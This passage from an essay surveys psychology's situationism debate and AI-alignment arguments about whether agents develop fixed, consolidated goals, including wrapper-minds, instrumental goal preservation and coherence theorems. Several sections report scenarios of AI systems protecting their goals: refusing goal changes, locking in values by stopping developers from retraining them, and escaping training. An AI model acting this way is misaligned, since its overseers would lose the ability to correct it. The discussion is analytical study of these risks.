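Whether two situations count as the same kind depends on the person. Someone who feels criticized at a bowling alley and at the office may respond defensively in both, though an observer would see little in common between them. In the earlier calculation about the child and the juice, a lesson carried over to the extent that two contexts shared features. Here, the shared feature is how the person interprets the situations. This creates a risk of circular reasoning, because a researcher could explain any behaviour by deciding afterwards what the situation must have meant to the person. Mischel and Shoda reduced this risk with a preliminary study in which children and staff at the camp told an interviewer everything they knew about particular children. Their descriptions often included circumstances, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The features that stood out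 were whether the encounter was pleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child, and the researchers chose the five situations to cover the combinations.

Mischel also argues that we shouldn't want people to behave the same way everywhere, because someone who can tell apart situations that call for different behaviour will usually do better than someone with one broad habit. Several philosophers have drawn on this work to defend virtue ethics, since a compassionate person would also act differently in different circumstances, for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory doesn't establish that much, since if-then patterns could belong to broad traits or very narrow ones, and could be vices.

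### From inconsistent behaviour to values

Nobody in this debate measured values directly. A trait is a tendency to behave in certain ways, and people don't always approve of their own tendencies. An introvert, for example, may wish to be more outgoing. Doris describes a married person whose colleague, after a long flirtation, suggests dinner while the spouse is away. He advises declining, because even someone who sincerely values fidelity may not act on that value after a few glasses of wine. If he is right, unfaithful behaviour doesn't show that the person lacked the value or that it was active only at home.

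Milgram's participants are a similar case. Many sweated, trembled and groaned while they continued to give shocks, which suggests that they still cared about the man in the other room. Some defenders of virtue ethics say that a competing virtue, such as obedience, outweighed their compassion. In another version of the experiment, two authorities gave contradictory orders, and participants stopped almost at once. They could have weighed obedience and compassion the same way in both versions, and stopped in the second because they couldn't obey both authorities.

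Mistakes can also make behaviour inconsistent. Students who ignored the smoke beside two calm strangers tended to decide that it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Suppose a student thinks that reporting a real fire is worth 100 and that a false alarm, which would embarrass her, is worth −10. Alone, she thinks there is a 20% chance of fire, so reporting is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12. The strangers' calm lowers her estimate to 5%, and reporting is now worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −4.5. She reports the smoke when she is alone and stays in her chair when she is with the strangers, though her utility function is the same. Likewise, some of the hurried seminary students may not have noticed that the man needed help, and for those who did, stopping had a downside that it didn't have for students with time to spare.

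The dime is harder to explain in this way. Finding one doesn't make the papers more valuable to their owner or easier to pick up. If a coin in a telephone really changes whether people help, it probably works through mood, and a person whose concern for strangers rises and falls with mood doesn't have fixed weights. Other experiments also suggest that mood affects helping. In one, people near a fragrant bakery or coffee shop were more willing to change a dollar bill for a stranger than those near a shop with no particular smell. The best evidence here against a single set of preferences therefore comes from minor favours and pleasant moods, and the dime study, its most dramatic example, is also the least reliable.

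The camp data fit shard theory more closely. Mischel and Shoda hold that features of a situation activate thoughts and feelings that depend on a person's earlier experience with those features, which is close to Pope and Turner's account of how a shard becomes active. But the researchers didn't observe how the children had acquired their patterns, and Mischel and Shoda also allow for inborn temperament. The patterns could also come from beliefs. A child who is hostile when others are friendly might have a value that only friendly approaches trigger, or might dislike humiliation in every situation and expect every friendly approach to be a trick.

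To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure trade-offs. They could ask how much time or money the same person will give up to help someone in two settings, after making sure the person has the same beliefs in both about how much the help is needed and what giving it would involve. If the person's preferences were consolidated, the amounts would match. The studies in this debate mostly counted how often people did something, which can't distinguish a change in what someone wants from a change in what they believe.

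Evidence about ordinary people also may not show what is possible. *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism* observes that the situationist challenge seems to have repelled more moral philosophers than it attracted. The most common reply to Doris and Harman is that virtue is rare, as Plato and Aristotle thought, so we should expect most people to fail the experiments. Doris answers that virtue ethics loses much of its appeal if hardly anyone can become virtuous. His objection is to virtue ethics as practical guidance, and a few people might still bring their values into line. Consolidation could likewise be an end point that most people never come close to reaching.

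If people do move toward it, older people should be more consistent than younger ones. *How Stable, Really?*, a research paper on fluctuations in personality, notes that traits are moderately consistent over long periods and become more so with age. But this is consistency over time, which can increase without a person behaving more similarly across situations. Someone who is patient at work and short-tempered at home at 30 may show the same pattern even more reliably at 60.

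## The agent with one fixed goal: the wrapper-mind debate

People act differently in different settings, and over a lifetime their aims change too. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI assumes an agent whose aim stays the same in every setting and forever. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, calls such an agent a wrapper-mind. Earlier that June, nostalgebraist had asked why anyone should expect a powerful AI to have this structure. The question listed several assumptions that usually come together:

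- The AI has a single terminal goal.
- Nothing that happens inside the AI ever changes this goal.
- The AI's outermost process serves the goal, or the AI at least behaves as if it had such a process.
- This process decides when and how to use each of the AI's abilities.

The wrapper is the outermost process. An AI with the goal of making paperclips might play excellent chess, but that goal doesn't determine which piece to move. A separate routine aimed at winning finds the moves, and the wrapper only controls when that routine runs. The same is true of broader abilities, such as planning or working out what people think. If separate routines do all the planning and problem-solving, it isn't obvious why they need a wrapper with a fixed goal.

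Humans don't seem to have a single fixed goal. Their goals change, and they often welcome this, yet they are far more capable than other apes. nostalgebraist asked for examples of natural selection or gradient descent producing a wrapper-mind, an agent with one fixed goal. The human case shows that general ability doesn't require a fixed goal, but it doesn't show whether systems much more capable than humans would acquire one. This matters for safety because an AI with changeable goals might be open to moral argument, while a wrapper-mind would not.

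### Single, consistent and fixed goals

The debate often runs together three properties. An agent's goal is single if it wants only one kind of thing. Its goals are consistent if it ranks outcomes on one scale and applies that scale in every situation. They are fixed if the ranking stays the same over time. An agent can have some of these properties without the others:

| Agent | Single | Consistent | Fixed |
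|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that only ever wants paperclips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person who weighs family, work and music the same way everywhere, all their life | No | Yes | Yes |
| A collector who wants only stamps this year and only coins next year | Yes | Yes, within each year | No |
| The maze-solving network, once its training has ended | No | Apparently not | Yes |

How strongly the maze network is pulled toward the cheese relative to the corner seems to depend on the maze's layout, but its weights no longer change, so the same layout will always produce the same pulls.

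nostalgebraist's challenge is about fixed goals. It doesn't matter for the question whether an AI's preferences must be consistent, or whether it wants paperclips or a complicated mixture of things. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared wrapper-minds to the people with tyrannical souls in Plato's *Republic*, in whom one desire rules all the others. Kokotajlo added that Plato's emphasis was on the single desire, while nostalgebraist's is on a goal that no discussion or learning can reach. Consolidation, by contrast, is a prediction about consistency. A mind with fully consolidated values could still revise them next year.

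Some critics replied that every agent has a fixed goal if we describe the goal broadly enough. One gave the example of a nine-year-old boy who doesn't care whether girls like him but probably will in five years. We could say his utility function will change, or we could define it to include the process that changes his preferences, so that it stays the same.

Whether this redescription is harmless depends on whether the agent would resist changing. Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined a paperclip maximizer that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. Suppose it can make 10 items a day for 100 days, and such a walrus is about to pass the window. If the machine wants paperclips now and seeing the walrus would change its goal, looking would mean 1,000 fewer paperclips, so it closes the blinds. If its goal has always been "paperclips before the walrus, staples afterwards",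 it expects to make 1,000 items that count toward that goal either way, so it has no reason to close the blinds. The two machines behave identically until they have a chance to prevent the change.

A commenter called Darcey raised a harder case, an AI that has to maximize paperclips but must learn from people what a paperclip is. It might discover that paperclips are for holding paper together, and so keep both paper and people around. If people began to clip thicker stacks, it might make bigger clips. Darcey thought this was a terrible design, since people could redirect the AI just by calling something else a paperclip. But it shows that what a fixed goal requires can change as the AI learns, if the goal refers to what people mean or want.

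Some proposals for safer AI use this idea. A commenter described an AI that is 95% sure people would value a cup of coffee at +1, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it has misunderstood them and fetching the coffee is as bad as extinction, at −10<sup>25</sup>. The expected value of fetching it is about −5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, so the AI finds out more first. Charlie Steiner, another critic, warned against trusting an AI just because it is uncertain about its goals. If none of the goals it is considering is close to what people want, its uncertainty doesn't help them.

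### Why an agent would protect its goal

An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep it. In the standard illustration, Gandhi refuses a pill that would turn him into a murderer because of what it would make him do, as Turner's cleaning robot does with its reward button. A paperclip maximizer would also refuse to become a staple maximizer. If it were powerful enough to stop its developers from correcting it, they would have only one chance to get its goal right.

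Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute part of this argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The usual argument relies only on means-rationality, which they argue doesn't require an agent to keep its goal.

A critic of Southan and colleagues illustrated their argument with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she leaves the wall unfinished, but by then she no longer wants it blue. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time. The critic disagreed, because Marian still wanted a blue wall when she decided not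 to press the button, and keeping that desire was a necessary means to getting one.

In the forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a commenter wrote down two ways in which an agent might evaluate its future. It might choose the action with the highest value of:

E[V<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>) + V<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>2</sub>) + …]

or the action with the highest value of:

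E[V<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>) + V<sub>2</sub>(s<sub>2</sub>) + …]

- s<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at time t.
- V<sub>0</sub> measures how good a state is by the agent's present goal.
- V<sub>t</sub> measures how good it is by whatever goal the agent has at time t.
- E is the average over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose that Marian's goal is worth 1 if she achieves it by the end of the second day, and that without the button she will come to want the wall left as it is. Judged by her present goal, pressing the button is worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0. Judged by the goals she will have later, both are worth 1, and not pressing saves her a day's work. The commenter pointed out that an agent that judges by its later goals would like to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. Another commenter cited a paper in which Tom Everitt and colleagues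 concluded that agents resist changes to their goals if they judge the future by their present goals.

Southan and colleagues claim only that an agent that dropped its goals would not be irrational about means. They don't predict that AI systems will do this. The claim is plausible for an agent that just wants to succeed at whatever it is currently trying to do. Gandhi is different because he cares about the victims, and they would still be dead even if he no longer minded. An agent that cares about what happens in the world judges the future by its present goal, and will normally protect that goal. Southan and colleagues accept that an AI might have such reasons, but not that every rational agent must have them.

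Whether an agent protects its goal also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose an agent that wants to make paperclips can choose between two actions. Each produces 10 paperclips today, but one also changes the agent's goal to baking cakes. An agent that considers only today is indifferent between them. If keeping its goal would let it make 10 paperclips a day for another 99 days, an agent that considers the whole period would count the change as a loss of 990 paperclips.

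All this concerns agents that already have a goal to protect. As nostalgebraist pointed out, it doesn't explain how a fixed goal would arise in a mind that lacks one.

### How a changing goal might become fixed

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, answered that Yudkowsky expects goals to start out unstable and become more stable. One reason is that stable goals should make an agent better at steering the future, so training or self-modification would favour them. Another is that an agent with changing goals resembles a group of agents fighting over resources. In Bensinger's example, Alice becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice may try to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two might agree to merge into a single agent with compromise goals, since both lose if they keep undoing each other's work.

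The story depends on human Alice caring about what happens while she is a werewolf. If she cares only about her human days, she has much less reason to interfere. Even if she does care, she might prefer to leave her values open to change. People who go to university often expect to come out with different interests, and few try to prevent it. They may value learning what is worth caring about more than they value their present interests. A mind whose goals drift will therefore stop them from changing only if doing so serves something it values at the time.

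Pope gave a reason why a mind's existing values might support adopting a new one. Suppose someone with ordinary moral rules, such as not stealing and being nice, has to decide which charity to support. The rules don't help much, so the person considers utilitarianism, which recommends whatever produces the most well-being. It gives clear guidance about charities but would also govern areas where the old rules worked well, so the person may limit it to certain questions or adopt a modified version. The old values favor adopting the new one because it helps with choices they don't settle, but they also limit its scope. On this account, openness to new values is useful to any learner that keeps meeting new kinds of situations.

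nostalgebraist doubted Bensinger's premise that stable optimizers are more effective. In practical work, nostalgebraist had found that strong optimization without any checks tends to produce extreme results that score well and are useless. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. For example, engineers use gradient descent every day, but never as the outermost process. They train a network, find that the test data were flawed or that the network is ten times too slow, change the setup and try again. Managers likewise prefer staff who check in with them to staff who write down a formal objective and pursue it at any cost, and constitutions limit rulers instead of relying on finding a perfect dictator.

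These examples show that people don't want to hand control to an optimizer whose target only approximates their own. They are weaker evidence about an agent with a goal of its own. If it wants only paperclips, then a universe full of paperclips isn't a case of Goodhart's law from its point of view. The examples are more relevant to a mind with vague and shifting values that is considering whether to replace them with a precise goal. Like the engineers, it might choose a goal that leaves out something it cares about. nostalgebraist asked whether any of us would agree to become a superintelligent utility maximizer with no guarantee that its goal matched our values, and suggested that a capable AI without a fixed goal would have the same doubts.

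A commenter replied that if the offer included every guarantee we want and as much time as we need, many more people might accept it, if not for themselves then for a separate machine. Another commenter suggested that training might produce a coherent optimizer even if a careful designer wouldn't, because training only penalizes bad behavior in the situations it covers.

### Values that change with beliefs

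In the follow-up essay, nostalgebraist argued that human values couldn't be a fixed goal, because they change as we learn. A child who loves "spaceships" at eight may love astronautical engineering at 18 and theoretical physics at 30. A wrapper-mind would be like the 30-year-old's intellect forever pursuing the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It could understand that the idea was naive, but its goal wouldn't change.

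The essay also discusses parents who say they love their child unconditionally. If a machine could turn the child's mind into Napoleon's, they might find that they don't love the result. nostalgebraist concludes that we have to be able to revise our values when we learn of new possibilities. Turner admired the essay but thought that the parents' love hadn't changed, that it had always been active only in certain contexts, and that the parents were now describing it more accurately. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, gave the standard reply that complicated human values may be a very detailed fixed goal. On that view, the parents' values had always ranked a child with Napoleon's mind low.

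So the same reaction could mean that the parents' values aren't fixed, are bound to context, or are fixed and complicated. Further observations could help distinguish these possibilities. If the love is bound to context, an old photograph might revive it for a while, even though the parents learn nothing new from it. A fixed ranking of outcomes couldn't explain that, unless the parents had forgotten something relevant. Turner's reading also shows that people can change what they say about their values without the values changing.

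nostalgebraist called wrapper-minds the common enemy of every other mind, including other wrapper-minds, because each wants to remake the whole world according to its own goal. This seems too strong. Hobson pointed out that an AI that wants apples would rather buy them from an orchard's owner than see the orchard destroyed in a war. Another reader imagined a paperclip maximizer with a 60% chance of defeating a staple maximizer, and expected the two to divide the universe in that proportion. Suppose a war would destroy 30% of everything. Fighting would then give the paperclip maximizer 0.6 × 70% = 42% on average and its rival 28%, compared with 60% and 40% from the division. People might not get such a bargain, since it depends on having enough power to make war costly.

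Goals that can change aren't automatically safer either. An AI whose goals change in response to walruses wearing hats isn't a wrapper-mind, but nobody could reason with it. Hobson argued that only a tiny fraction of minds with changeable goals would respond to evidence and moral argument as humans do. Another commenter added that a superintelligence would already have considered any argument we could offer. nostalgebraist's hope therefore depends on AI systems changing their goals in roughly the ways people do, a much more specific condition than having no fixed goal.

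### Thane Ruthenis's defence of wrapper-minds

Thane Ruthenis offered the most detailed argument that training produces wrapper-minds. Ruthenis accepted that agents go through a stage of having context-bound values, but expected training to push them beyond it. In this argument, R is the rule that training uses to score behaviour.

In a narrow environment, an agent can rely on habits, just as a calculator can do arithmetic without a goal. A collection of context-bound values can also substitute for R if the situations are familiar. But if training includes a huge variety of environments, some of them completely new to the agent, then whatever its habits and values jointly aim at will differ from R in some of those environments, and the agent will score badly there. Ruthenis concluded that the only way to make an agent do well in every environment is to give it R itself as a goal.

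Ruthenis also argued that the agent would come to pursue nothing else. Some environments offer so few resources that an agent with a side interest will fail. Each failure produces an update that weakens the side interest, until it disappears.

How fast this happens depends on how often the side interest does harm. Suppose it takes up 5% of the agent's resources, and this turns success into failure in one environment out of 200. Dropping the interest would then raise the success rate by half a percentage point. Training would favour this so weakly that the run might end before the interest disappeared. Ruthenis allowed for this by predicting only a movement toward wrapper-minds, which might stop halfway, as it has in humans.

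One critic objected that Ruthenis had combined a claim about an agent's structure with a claim about its goal. An agent might have a wrapper that serves a goal other than R, and pursue R during training only because this helps it achieve that goal. It would score as well as an agent that wants R, so selecting agents by score wouldn't favour either. The critic also thought the argument risked circularity, because Ruthenis can always explain an agent that doesn't pursue R by saying that its training wasn't varied enough. An agent can also avoid updates in ways other than pursuing R, such as no longer trying anything new or escaping from the training process.

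Ruthenis then restated the argument. If the environments are too varied for the agent to memorize a response to each, it needs a way to generate new strategies as it goes. Strategies that don't serve R earn low scores, so training should shape this generator to serve R, and the generator should have authority over the agent's older habits. The critic agreed that a capable agent needs a generator, but not that the generator must be in charge. The agent could use it as a tool to serve its existing values whenever it met an unfamiliar problem. Human planning seems to work this way, since people can plan a wedding, a bank robbery or a life without children.

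Turner added that training can stop changing an agent without having produced a wrapper-mind. Suppose an agent tries to win when playing chess and to reach the door when crossing a room. If it does both perfectly, training has nothing to correct. Ruthenis replied that real situations would be too varied for any such list of goals to cover, and gave the cheese-seeking mouse as an example. With enough variety, training should produce an agent that could work out what counts as cheese in an alien labyrinth and go to it. Ruthenis did not expect the agent to seek reward for its own sake.

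Other readers doubted that an agent could work everything out from one goal in practice, since habits are much faster. Ruthenis replied that planning and habits can work together, as when a person decides to make coffee and leaves the muscle movements to habit. Ruthenis thought people could act almost like wrapper-minds for a while, for instance when trying to earn their first million dollars, though most change their targets often and like doing so.

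The argument gives a good reason to expect varied training to produce flexible pursuit of fairly general goals, but a weaker reason to expect those goals never to change. An agent that loses interest in R halfway through an attempt earns less reward, so training discourages drift within an attempt. But if attempts last a day, training does not directly discourage drift that takes a month. The agent might still keep its goal for longer, either because nothing disturbs the goal or because the agent chooses to protect it, but that choice depends on what the agent values.

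### Whether AI systems will lock in their goals

Nesov argued that nostalgebraist had missed the main point of disagreement, which was that even if the first advanced AI systems aren't wrapper-minds, they might turn themselves into wrapper-minds or build them. Nesov reasoned that an agent with a fixed goal would use the universe's resources far more efficiently, so never building one would waste an enormous opportunity. Nesov agreed that humans aren't wrapper-minds but thought they should eventually build one to manage the universe. Nesov also hoped that early AI systems trained on human text would have goals as vague as ours, and might therefore give weight to human wishes when they settled on more definite goals.

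The efficiency argument appeals only to minds that care how the distant universe turns out. A mind that cares mainly about particular people and projects might not object to the waste. Another commenter, interstice, questioned whether efficiency requires building a wrapper-mind. A civilization of humanlike AIs that bargained well might act, as a whole, as if it had one goal. A small mistake in a wrapper-mind's goal could ruin everything, but the civilization might still produce an outcome worth having if its members were designed slightly wrong.

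Someone might also build a wrapper-mind deliberately. A commenter called lc sketched a short program that repeatedly queries an all-knowing oracle for the action that will lead to the most paperclips, and then takes it. Pope replied that the oracle is the difficult part, because training a system to pursue many different goals would probably give it many goals of its own, which wouldn't be easy to replace with paperclips. AlphaZero is the nearest existing example. nostalgebraist considers it an exception that its designers made on purpose, and notes that its network plays well even without the tree search.

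In a later discussion of which goals advanced AI systems will have, one participant doubted that the goals would stay fixed, because many companies are building different systems and developers keep training them on new data. This participant thought it more useful to ask which systems would survive longest, and expected survival to become the dominant goal. Another participant replied that within a few years AI systems would be smart enough to lock in their values, so the goals they have at that point are the ones that matter.

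To do this, a system would have to stop its developers from retraining it, or persuade them not to. It would also have to know its own goals. Another commenter observed that humans and language-model agents act partly on goals they can state and partly on goals implicit in how they make decisions, and that they can be wrong about what they really want. A system might therefore preserve its stated goal while still acting on others it hasn't recognized.

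## A choice between two values in an unfamiliar situation: the case for a common currency

A system can lock in a ranking of outcomes only if it has one. An assistant with context-bound values might weigh comfort against candour differently in support chats and in software tests, and have no settled way of weighing them in a hospital, which its training didn't cover. The main argument for consolidation is about such unfamiliar situations.

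Suppose a cleaning robot learned to pick up trash in one building and to save its battery in another. In a third building, a piece of trash lies at the end of a long corridor, so both values are active. Whether the robot fetches the trash or leaves it, its choice puts a limit on how much charge it will give up for one item. If it makes such choices reliably, something must set the rate of exchange between charge and trash. Shard theory implies this too, since bids can settle a decision only if something compares their sizes.

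A shared scale of this kind is a common currency. But a rate that applies in one corridor falls far short of consolidation, which requires the same rate everywhere. The argument is also incomplete without an explanation of where a general rate would come from and why several local rates wouldn't work just as well.

### How a planner could turn habits into goals

Before defending wrapper-minds, Thane Ruthenis proposed a mechanism in *Value Formation*. It starts with an agent that has many heuristics, simple rules that recommend an action when a situation has particular features. Together they earn the agent perhaps half of the possible reward. The environment is too complex for fixed rules to do much better, so training adds a general planner. The planner takes a model of the world and a target, and searches for actions that would achieve the target.

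The planner needs a target, and training can't easily make reward that target because the agent may have no concept of whatever the reward depends on. Pursuing reward directly would also bypass the heuristics, which contain useful know-how missing from the agent's model of the world. Ruthenis therefore expects the planner to work out what each heuristic tends to achieve.

In one of Ruthenis's examples, a person camping in a forest hears crunching at night and is suddenly on guard. The reaction depends on hearing a particular sound, so it is useless beside a noisy waterfall. If the camper works out that the reaction protects against ambush by predators, they can camp away from the waterfall and watch for movement in the grass. The explicit goal still guides behavior where the original cue is missing.

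Ruthenis calls the next step value compilation. If several goals seem to serve one purpose, the planner adopts that purpose. A vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows may conclude that he values status, and happily exchange them for yachts and champagne. A conflict can also disappear when the planner considers what a goal was for. A smoker who cares about their health might realize that smoking was a way to relax and feel cool, and carry a stylish fidget toy instead.

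Some conflicts remain, and for these the planner needs a rate of exchange. Ruthenis suggests that it can get one from the strengths with which the heuristics already compete. Suppose the robot's trash heuristic has a strength of 3 for every item on the floor, and its battery heuristic has a strength of 1 for every missing unit of charge. The planner can treat the sum of these strengths as a cost:

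3 × (items left) + 1 × (units of charge missing)

A robot that minimizes this objective will spend up to 3 units of charge on an item, even in a building it has never seen.

This explains how a rate could exist before anyone trained the robot on the trade-off, but not why the rate should be sensible. Ruthenis notes that different heuristics need not use comparable scales. One might range from 0 to 10 and another from 30 to 500, so the first would always lose. The trash heuristic might also have a strength of 4 in the kitchen and 1 in the yard. The planner could keep both numbers or replace them with one, and Ruthenis reports finding no compact general rule for resolving conflicts.

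The outcome can also depend on the order of events. Ruthenis imagines someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them. This person would run from a real spider but rarely meets one, so they conclude "I like spiders". Then they move to a country full of them. They might decide to like spiders from a distance, or learn to suppress the fear. Someone who had experienced all three reactions from the start might have concluded that spiders are neat but frightening.

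A commenter on *Value Formation* disputed that heuristics would lose control to the planner. The commenter saw utility as a "contextual yardstick" for trade-offs, such as between chances to eat ice cream and chances to make diamonds, rather than as something the agent maximizes everywhere. Ruthenis replied that an agent with both interests would work out which trade-offs it was willing to make, then choose plans with the highest weighted sum of diamonds and ice cream. The agent might have a limit, such as 1,000 ice creams, beyond which more would add nothing.

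Both sides accept that each choice trades one value against the other at some rate. They disagree about whether the agent will use the same rate in every context. The best reason to expect that it will is that using different rates can be wasteful.

### A robot with two prices for trash

Suppose the robot learned to clean the kitchen, where it was beside its charger, and the yard, where a flat battery left it stranded in the rain. It will now use up to 4 units of charge to pick up an item in the kitchen, but only up to 1 unit in the yard. Then it has to clean both on a single battery. It uses 4 units on the last item it picks up in the kitchen, and leaves many items in the yard that would have taken 1.2 units each.

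If the robot skipped that kitchen item, it would save 4 units of charge. Picking up two more items in the yard would use 2.4 of those units, so it would finish the day with one more item and 1.6 more units of charge. We don't need to know how much trash is worth compared with charge, because the robot would have more of both.

A swap of this kind is available whenever the robot spends more units on an item in one place than it would have needed for an item it left in another. No such swaps remain when the robot applies the same limit everywhere, taking every item that needs fewer units than the limit and leaving every item that needs more. With a limit of 2 units per item, for example, it would skip the last kitchen item and collect the yard items, which need 1.2 units each.

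Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a hospital example to make the same argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In an experiment published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other needs. Most were angry that he would even consider the question. But other spending saves lives too. In Yudkowsky's version, a $100,000 dialysis machine saves three people, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses saves 100.

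If Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible, his choices have to fit a single price per life. Otherwise he could move money from one use to another and save more people with the same budget. He doesn't have to care about money or have a price in mind. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and there are no options in between, then any price in that range describes what he does.

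The options also have to be small compared with the budget. With $100 million to spend, Robert can't buy a $200 million programme that saves 100,000 people, although it costs only $2,000 per life. In the robot example, charge saved in the kitchen must also be usable in the yard. If the robot recharges fully between the two, saving charge in the kitchen doesn't help it in the yard, and using different exchange rates for charge in the two places may be efficient.

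### When efficient policies maximize a weighted sum

The general result concerns Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider a machine that acts for two people with different utility functions, but the mathematics applies equally to two values in one agent. They show that a Pareto-optimal policy is one with the highest possible value of:

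w<sub>1</sub> E[U<sub>1</sub>] + w<sub>2</sub> E[U<sub>2</sub>]

- U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub> measure how well things turn out by each of the two values.
- E is again the average over possible outcomes.
- w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> are fixed weights that add up to 1. Critch and Russell allow a weight of zero, but a policy could then waste something that has no weight, so it is safer to require both to be positive.

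We can see why this works by plotting each policy as a point, with its average score on one value on the horizontal axis and its average score on the other on the vertical axis. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between two policies, it can also reach the points on the line between them. The reachable points therefore fill a shape without dents. At any point on the upper-right edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

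It matters whether the agent can toss a coin to choose between policies. Suppose one policy scores (10, 0) on the two values, another scores (0, 10), and a cautious one scores (4, 4). Neither extreme policy beats the cautious one on both values. Yet no weights select the cautious policy, because if the weights sum to 1, its weighted score is always 4, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5. If the agent can toss a coin between the extremes, it scores (5, 5) on average, which beats the cautious policy on both values, so the cautious policy is no longer efficient.

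Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, cite such dents as a reason a single reward number can't represent every sensible trade-off. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, show that the dents disappear in a standard class of problems with discounted rewards if the policy can choose actions at random. But randomizing only helps an agent that cares about averages. Someone who needs both food and water every day would rather have (4, 4) for certain than a coin toss between all food and all water. They could still maximize expected utility, but their utility wouldn't be a weighted sum of the two amounts.

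The weights can also depend on which options are available. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers agents whose preferences aren't a weighted sum, provided that they always prefer an improvement on one objective that doesn't worsen the others. Their best policy is still Pareto-optimal, and it can be a mixture of a few deterministic policies. So some set of weights fits each problem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the same weights fit every problem.

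Suppose a robot tries to maximize the number of trash items it collects multiplied by the grams of dust it collects, and spends an hour in each house. In the first house, it can collect one item or one gram per minute. It does best by splitting the hour equally, which gives 30 items and 30 grams. In the second house, it can collect one item or four grams per minute, and an equal split is again best, giving 30 items and 120 grams. The robot gives up one gram of dust for each item in the first house and four grams in the second. Within each house considered alone, it could not collect more of one without collecting less of the other.

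Across both houses, the robot collects 60 pieces of trash and 150 grams of dust. It could have collected 60 pieces and 240 grams by picking up only trash in the first house and only dust in the second. A single set of weights therefore follows only if one policy covers both houses and the agent values the totals. Training that scores each house separately would reward the robot for keeping a different exchange rate between trash and dust in each house.

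### Values that disagree about the facts

The fixed weights also depend on shared beliefs. In Critch and Russell's main example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it promises the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

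Both prefer the promise. To keep it after seeing the cake, a robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it sees, then maximize the sum with these new weights instead of the old ones. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27, while splitting it is worth 20.

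Pope and Turner think that shards share one model of the world, in which case they would not disagree about what the world is like. But Udell allowed that shards might classify the world in different ways. An efficient bargain between such shards could produce priorities that shift with what the agent sees. From outside, this would look a lot like context-bound values, even though the agent would be wasting nothing as judged by the values that went into the bargain.

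### Whether kitchen trash and yard trash are the same thing

The swap benefited the robot on the assumption that every item of trash has the same value. Suppose instead that the robot values an item in the kitchen at 4 units of charge, perhaps because of the food there, and an item in the yard at 1. It would then give up a kitchen item worth 4 units for two yard items worth 2 in total and 1.6 units of charge. Since that adds up to only 3.6, the robot was right to refuse.

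This robot also has a common currency, but uses it to compare three goods instead of two. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* treats the hospital the same way. Robert might value the life of a 10-year-old as much as the lives of five 70-year-olds. He would then no longer save as many lives as possible, but he would still need a consistent rate between the two groups to avoid losing people in one without saving anyone in the other.

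Yudkowsky illustrates what goes wrong without a common currency using a trader who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples and gained nothing. Each trade might be reasonable alone, but no fixed value of an orange in apples justifies all three.

We could excuse even her by saying that she values an orange more in the morning. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives a similar example, in which someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Perhaps they wanted a banana at first, then a carrot, then an apple. We can describe any behaviour as maximizing utility by assigning a high utility to exactly what the agent does and none to anything else.

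AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a creature that only wants to make the right twitch in each detailed situation, whatever happens next. The definition of utility allows this. Likewise, someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays to come back may simply have wanted to be in Paris for a while.

The argument has content only if we restrict what utility can depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth considers values over the state of the world at some final time. If only the final state counts, the person who paid three pennies to get an apple back can't justify the payment by pointing to the banana they had along the way. Bales concludes that any useful prediction needs an assumption of this sort about what advanced AI systems will want, which makes the argument less general than it first seemed.

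Training can partly support the assumption of a common currency. If developers reward the robot for the total number of items in the bin and the charge left at the end of the day, a policy that trades charge for items at a single rate earns more reward than one that uses two rates. The updates therefore favour a single rate, however we describe the robot's own utilities. If the reward counts kitchen trash for more, the updates favour two rates instead. This argument applies only to situations in training, so it can't guarantee that the robot will use the same rate in a garage it has never seen.

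### Agents with no rate at all

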